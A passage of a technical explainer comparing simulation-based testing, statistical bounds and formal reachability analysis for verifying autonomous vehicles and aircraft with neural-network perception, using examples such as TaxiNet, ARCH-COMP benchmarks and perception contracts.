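Vin and colleagues say the comparison is with testing the whole system, but their logs show that the 91.55% also came from testing the perception contract and combining it with the other parts. A single distance error of more than 0.1 m breaks that contract, even if the car stays well clear of the one ahead. Checking the 5 m requirement directly might therefore have given a higher bound.

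The logs also give reason to doubt the sensor guarantees. In the tests across all scenes, 220 of 3,594 valid runs broke the perception contract. In the tests restricted to the 65% of scenes without guarantees, 197 of 3,643 did. If perception never failed in the other 35%, the tests across all scenes should have produced only about 130 violations. Either the two sets of tests differed in some other way, or the simulated sensors sometimes break the guarantees that the argument relies on. If the sensors do break them, the 94.59% would not be justified, and ScenicProver would not detect this because it doesn't simulate the scenes with guarantees.

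The second case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind, did include a direct test of the whole system for comparison. All 1,752 runs passed, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of passing, at 99.9% confidence. With contracts, ScenicProver simulated 1,738 runs outside the sensors' and drone's rated conditions and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes because a proof covered them. All the simulated runs passed, and the bound rose to 99.81%. This cut the upper bound on the failure probability by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

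Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took considerable time. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Using AI doesn't weaken the result, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs. A larger limitation for learned perception is that neither study used a neural network to process images. The simulated camera in the braking study adds a small random error to the true distance.

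### From the simulated failure rate to the real one

ScenicProver's bounds, like all bounds computed from simulated runs, apply to the simulated system. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether failure rates are similar in simulation and on the road. In their invented example, 17 of 500 scenarios on the road end in a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 in simulation (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails the check. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes.

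The team in the example then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval applies only to the rate in the simulator. If the rate on the road can differ from the simulated rate by up to two percentage points, it could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%, and more simulations would not narrow that range.

The check is weakest for rare failures. If a car crashes once in 100,000 scenarios, 500 scenarios on the road will almost certainly include no crash, and a simulator that can't produce crashes would match that result. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that confidence in a simulator must also rest on evidence about its physical models and how its developers built it.

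## How does testing compare with formal over-approximation?

Statistical bounds always leave some scenes untested. Reachability analysis covers every scene of a model at once by calculating with sets of states instead of single runs. It starts from a set that contains every allowed starting state and passes it through the perception component, the controller and the equations of motion. The result is a set that contains every state the system can reach one time step later. The analysis then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets contains a state that breaks the requirement, no run of the model can break it.

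The exact sets usually have shapes too complicated to store, so tools compute over-approximations, which are larger sets with simpler shapes. An over-approximation includes every behaviour of the model, but it can also include behaviours that the model doesn't have.

### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane. The perception component reports $x+e$, where $e$ is its error, and the controller moves the car back by half the reported distance:

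$$x' = x+u,\qquad u=-0.5\,(x+e).$$

The car starts with $x$ between −1 and 1, the error stays between −0.2 and 0.2, and the requirement is $|x|\le 1.5$. Substituting $u$ into the first equation gives $x'=0.5x-0.5e$, so the exact set of next values of $x$ is $[-0.6,\,0.6]$, which is well within the required bound.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of over-approximation, stores only the smallest and largest value of each quantity, so it does not record how $u$ depends on $x$. It bounds $x+e$ by $[-1.2,\,1.2]$ and $u$ by $[-0.6,\,0.6]$, and therefore $x+u$ by $[-1.6,\,1.6]$. This last interval includes values above 1.5, so the proof fails although the car is safe. To reach 1.6, the car would have to start at $x=1$ and move another 0.6 m in the same direction, but $u$ is 0.6 only if the car starts at $x=-1$.

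The error grows with every step. After ten steps, interval arithmetic bounds the car's distance from the centre at 69 m, while the true maximum is about 0.2 m.

Unlike simulation, the exact calculation also shows that the car never gets more than 1 m from the centre, however long it drives. Since $[-0.6,\,0.6]$ lies inside the starting set $[-1,\,1]$, the same argument applies at every later step. A set that the system can't leave once it starts inside is called an invariant.

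### Keeping track of dependencies

A zonotope repairs the example by writing every quantity in terms of shared symbols that range from −1 to 1. With $x=\alpha$ and $e=0.2\beta$,

$$u=-0.5\alpha-0.1\beta,\qquad x'=\alpha+u=0.5\alpha-0.1\beta.$$

The two $\alpha$ terms partly cancel, and the range of $x'$ is the exact $[-0.6,\,0.6]$. The cost is that the list of symbols grows. Each time step brings a new perception error and needs a new symbol, and so does every part of a neural network that isn't a straight line. A common type of neuron passes on its input $z$ if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If $z=\alpha$ can have either sign, a zonotope can enclose the output in

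$$0.5\alpha+0.25+0.25\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a new symbol. At $\alpha=-1$ this allows any output from −0.5 to 0, although the neuron outputs exactly 0. A network with 1,000 such neurons can add 1,000 symbols per time step. Tools therefore merge symbols from time to time, which saves memory but loses some of the dependencies again.

Taylor models handle nonlinear equations by storing a polynomial and an interval that bounds the remaining error. For a vehicle whose sideways movement depends on the sine of its heading $\theta$, the polynomial can be $\theta-\theta^3/6$, which is off by less than 0.0003 for headings up to half a radian (about 29°). The polynomials can become very long. With 12 variables and all terms up to the fifth degree, each one has 6,188 terms.

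The tool can also split the starting set. If it treats the cars left and right of the centre separately, plain interval arithmetic gives a largest distance of 1.1 m in the lane-keeping example, which is enough for the proof. However, halving each of 12 variables produces 4,096 boxes, each of which needs its own calculation.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A falsifier and an over-approximation make opposite errors:

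| Result | Falsifier | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a violation | The model really fails | The model may fail, or it may be a false alarm |
| Reports no violation | The model may still fail in an untested scene | The model is safe |

Here a false alarm is a warning about a failure that the model itself can't produce. A method is sound if it never misses a failure of the model. Soundness is easy to achieve and useless by itself, because a tool that always outputs "may fail" is sound.

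False alarms are common in practice. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results from four tools that over-approximate the behavior of systems with neural-network controllers. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, the simulated runs look stable, but the set computed by CORA grows without limit and the proof fails. For a small drone with starting values between −0.4 and 0.4 in six variables, JuliaReach could not confirm what the simulations suggested. It succeeded when each range was 100 times narrower, which shrinks the set of starting values to a trillionth of its original volume.

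Testing and formal over-approximation both give results that hold only for the model they analyze. In one benchmark, a controller has to bring a pendulum's angle into a set range within half a second. Three tools proved that it does, for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, used a model with continuous updates and found a run that violates the requirement. Both results are correct for their own model, so an engineer has to know which model matches the real controller.

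### How large a system can the tools handle?

The ARCH-COMP competition is a good indication of the current scale. The networks in this category have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and none of them processes images. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove a result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
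| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, training on sets of states | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Drone | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | not reported | no proof |

The proof in the first row is impressive because it covers every starting gap from 79 to 100 m and a range of speeds, in less time than a single run in a realistic driving simulator can take. But the computation required rises quickly. For the drone, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts.

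Engineers can make a proof easier by changing how they train the controller, as well as by changing the tool. The two robot controllers are the same size, but CORA verified the one trained on sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single states.

From 2025 to 2026, the tools mostly got faster. The benchmarks did not change, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same ones as the year before. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

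### Why cameras are the obstacle

The original TaxiNet network takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, compared with 12 for the largest input in the competition. But size is not the only problem. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write one time step of a camera-based system as

$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\ g(h(s(x_t,c)))\big).$$

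The camera $s$ takes a picture from state $x_t$ under conditions $c$, such as light and road surface. The network $h$ turns the picture into an estimate, the controller $g$ chooses an action, and $f$ gives the vehicle's next state. Engineers can write formulas for $f$, $g$ and even $h$, though the one for $h$ is very long. They can't do this for $s$, because the formula would have to describe every picture the camera could take from a given position. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method exists for this.

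A verification tool could allow every possible picture as input, but the network could then output almost anything, and the proof would fail for any useful system. The tool could instead allow small changes to each pixel of a recorded picture, but that covers only noise. A tyre mark or a change in the light alters some pixels far more.

Researchers have therefore put various substitutes in place of the camera, the network or both.

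### Geometric camera models

The most direct substitute is a formula for how a known scene appears in a picture. In a simple pinhole camera, a point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears $fX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the picture, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f=1000$, a runway edge line 10 m to the side and 50 m ahead appears 200 pixels from the centre. If the aircraft could be up to half a metre further left or right, the line appears between 190 and 210 pixels from the centre. A tool can let each pixel in this band take any value from dark tarmac to white paint, keep the other pixels fixed, and pass the resulting set of pictures through the network.

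Treating pixels separately loses the dependencies between them, as in the lane-keeping example. The over-approximated set then also includes images in which the line breaks into scattered dots, and the network may do badly on those, which causes false alarms.

The guarantee from formal over-approximation doesn't depend on test data, but it holds only if the scene contains nothing the engineer left out of the model. In the taxiing study by Fremont and colleagues, the aircraft's own shadow caused failures in the afternoon. A proof based on a geometric model with runway markings but no shadow could have been valid for that model and still missed these failures. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) adds that realistic sensors are hard to model under changing conditions, and that network verification generally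 works only for networks of modest size.

### A generative network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, a team at Stanford University trained a network to generate the images instead. This generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that account for differences between images taken from the same position and heading, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. Its output feeds into the taxiing network, so the two form a single network with four inputs, which is small enough for existing verification tools.

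The proof works as follows:

1. Divide all positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and half a degree high.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture can cause.
3. Use these limits to find all the cells that the aircraft could reach one time step later.
4. Mark every cell beyond the edge of the runway as unsafe. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

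An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell provably stays on the runway. The unmarked cells cover every sideways position on the runway, provided the heading is reasonably straight. The marked cells, for which the result is inconclusive, lie near the runway's edges at headings that point outwards. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the aircraft also reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

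These results hold only for images the generator can produce. The Stanford team trained it on 10,000 simulated images from a single 200 m stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. If that stretch contains no crossing runway, the generator has not learned to produce one, yet the aircraft in the study by Fremont and colleagues veered off most severely at a crossing.

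To check the generator, the team calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. This measures similarity, but the proof covers a real image only if the generator can produce it exactly. An exact match is very unlikely, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover any real images. Adding a margin of pixel noise around each generated image would help, and the team lists this as future work.

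A poor generator can make the proof easier. One version produced only pictures taken from between the dashes of the centreline. Fewer pictures mean a smaller range of steering angles, so a proof using this version could look stronger while covering less. The team noticed the fault and used a better generator.

The method also required a much simpler system. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the team reduced the colour pictures to 8 by 16 grey pixels and replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

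### Bounds on the perception error

A proof can also leave out images and instead assume a limit on the error in the network's estimate. This assumption is a perception contract, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes as an over-approximation of the perception component over at least part of its environment.

The lane-keeping example shows how to derive a contract from the requirement. If the car must stay within 1 m of the centre, then $0.5x-0.5e$ must lie between −1 and 1, so the estimate $x+e$ must lie between $2x-2$ and $2x+2$. At $x=1$, any estimate from 0 to 4 is acceptable. The network may overestimate the distance by 3 m, but it may not underestimate it by more than 1 m, because an estimate on the other side of the centre would take the car past the 1 m limit.

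Hsieh and colleagues automate this for a lane-keeping vehicle and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They use the network's recorded outputs to find how its typical estimate depends on the true value. They then construct the largest set of outputs around this estimate for which the controller still keeps the vehicle safe, and check the safety of the result with a program-analysis tool. Finally, they measure how often the real network's outputs fall inside the set. This share exceeded 90% in some conditions but was low in parts of the state space.

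The proof that the vehicle is safe if the contract holds is rigorous, but the claim that the real network meets the contract rests on data, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* acknowledges. If a tester checks 4,000 independent pictures and every estimate satisfies the contract, the bound for tests without failures still allows up to about one picture in 1,300 to violate it. At 20 pictures a second, that is roughly one violation a minute. A violation doesn't necessarily cause an accident, but it means the proof no longer applies.

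### Working out what the network must get right

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates which outputs are acceptable without using the network or any images. The paper models the taxiing aircraft with a small number of positions and headings, and lets the perception component output anything at every step. A program then works backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. This set of sequences is the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees safety in the model, so any network that violates it can cause a failure.

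Unlike compositional falsification, the weakest assumption covers every mixture of right and wrong outputs, including those of a detector that loses track of an object and finds it again, but it requires a much simpler model of the vehicle.

The coarsest version has three positions (left, centre, right) and three headings, so the network has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is on the right and heading further right, the acceptable outputs are the three that make the controller turn left, including one that wrongly places the aircraft in the centre. If the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, any single output is acceptable. Engineers can use such rules to test or train a network on individual pictures.

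With 303 possible outputs, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, and the program found the assumption in 82 seconds on a laptop.

The assumption can also serve as a monitor that intervenes during taxiing when the network produces an unacceptable output, so the aircraft's safety doesn't depend on how good the network is. However, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that, for both networks they examined, the chance of the network breaking the assumption approaches 100% as the drive gets longer. The aircraft would need a safe response, such as stopping, for when the monitor intervenes.

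The monitor also relies heavily on the model of the aircraft. It has no access to the true position, so in effect it calculates the position from the commands alone. This works in the model because the starting position and the commands determine every later position. In the coarsest version, the monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. If wind or an uneven surface pushed the real aircraft sideways, the calculated position would no longer match the real one.

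### Probabilities from test data

A contract gives a yes-or-no condition, and a real network will sometimes break it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead calculate how likely the aircraft is to fail, given how often the network makes each kind of mistake. They ran Boeing's TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted the outputs for each true state. Of the 7,035 pictures in which the aircraft was heading straight, the network reported straight in 4,748, left in 2,139 and right in 148. Their model of the system therefore uses probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1% for these outputs.

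These probabilities replace both the camera and the network. If $\alpha(s,y)$ is the probability of estimate $y$ in true state $s$, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step is

$$P(s,s')=\sum_{y}\alpha(s,y)\,\big[f(s,g(y))=s'\big],$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the controller's response to $y$ takes the aircraft to $s'$, and 0 otherwise. A standard program then computes the probability of ever leaving the taxiway. The size of the network makes no difference, and a calculation over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds.

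A model estimated from test data can miss behaviour that the data don't show, so it is not an over-approximation. Among 398 pictures taken from the far left, the network never output a position on the right, so the model treats this mistake as impossible. By the usual 95% bound, the mistake could still occur in up to 0.75% of such pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final probability, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data. The program that computed these intervals could handle only four time steps within two hours.

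The model also treats mistakes at different steps as independent, whereas real mistakes tend to persist. If the network wrongly reports a left heading in 30.4% of pictures, the probability of five such mistakes in a row is about 0.26% if the pictures are independent. If dim light causes the mistake, five in a row may be almost as likely as one. The same problem affects a safeguard in the study that rejects doubtful pictures and takes new ones. It rejects 17.9% of pictures, so ten rejections in a row would happen about three times in 100 million if the pictures were independent, but a second picture from the same spot usually looks much like the first.

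Watson and colleagues address part of this problem by separating bright pictures from dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright pictures and 53.87% on the dark ones. The table shows the probability of failure within 40 steps, where failure means going more than 8 m from the centreline or turning more than 35° away from it. In at least 90% of cases, the aircraft starts near the centreline with a roughly straight heading. In the rest, it starts in the worst possible state.

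| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling the pictures gives a figure ten times too high for bright conditions and much too low for dark ones. The absolute values are less informative than the differences between them. The model has only five positions and three headings, and Watson and colleagues themselves caution readers against taking the high probabilities at face value. The model also omits shadows that stay in the picture for several seconds, unless someone adds them as a separate condition.

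When the timing of lighting changes is unknown, the method can bound the risk for any order of bright and dark periods. Suppose each period has a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$ from any starting condition in a suitable range, and the aircraft is still within that range after every period it survives. The risk over $k$ periods is then at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For TaxiNet, $\varepsilon$ was 0.306, so the bound is 84% after five periods, which is valid for the model but too weak to be useful.

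### What the methods established about TaxiNet

The taxiing aircraft is the best case for comparing the methods, although the studies used different networks and requirements.

| Method | Result | What it rests on | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 44.8% of runs broke the relaxed requirement; dim light, a shadow and a crossing runway were among the causes | The flight simulator and the chosen scenario | 33 hours of simulated taxiing |
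| Generative network | The aircraft stays on the runway from most starts | Generated pictures from one 200 m stretch, and a small network | Not reported |
| Weakest assumption | All output sequences that keep the aircraft safe | A coarse model of the aircraft and controller | 0.1 to 82 seconds |
| Probabilities from pooled pictures | Probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far | 11,108 representative pictures and independent mistakes | Under 0.1 seconds; hours for confidence intervals |
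| Probabilities for bright and dark | 3% to 55% risk, depending on the light | The same, with the pictures sorted by light | 80 seconds |

The Stanford proof is consistent with the failures found by Fremont and colleagues, because it concerns a different network and a single stretch of runway, while the falsification runs covered far more varied conditions. On this system, falsification revealed more about the causes of failure because it used the detailed images that the formal methods had to simplify or remove. The formal methods cover every run of a simpler model and can establish facts that simulation can't, such as which perception errors are harmless.

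The weakest assumption is the only formal result in the table that doesn't depend on a sample of images, but it is also the only one that gives no information about how the real network behaves.

### Combining proof and falsification

Most tools in the ARCH-COMP category use both testing and formal over-approximation. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because rounding errors might make an ordinary simulation show a violation that isn't there. If no run fails, CORA attempts a proof. Simulating first saves time on unsafe systems. In a benchmark with a simple aeroplane, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and confirmed a violation in 2 seconds.

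CROWN-Reach combines a search for failures with splitting of the starting set. When the over-approximation for one part of the set is too large to prove the property, the tool can divide that part and try again. A single failing run from any part disproves the property. More computing time could help with the parts that remain undecided.

The same division of work would suit systems with cameras. In the Stanford study, the inconclusive cells lie near the edges of the runway, so a falsifier with a realistic simulator could start there to find which cells contain real failures. It would still have to test the cells proved safe, because the proof covers only generated images. Contracts can also guide a search. Hsieh and colleagues suggest looking at where the network fits its contract poorly to find conditions in which it is fragile.

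A contract can also change how the vehicle drives. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a system that computes the set of states that could have produced the network's estimate and chooses its action for the riskiest of them. If a contract limits the error to 5 m and the network reports an obstacle at 40 m, the car brakes as if the obstacle were at 35 m. A falsifier can search for images on which the error exceeds 5 m.
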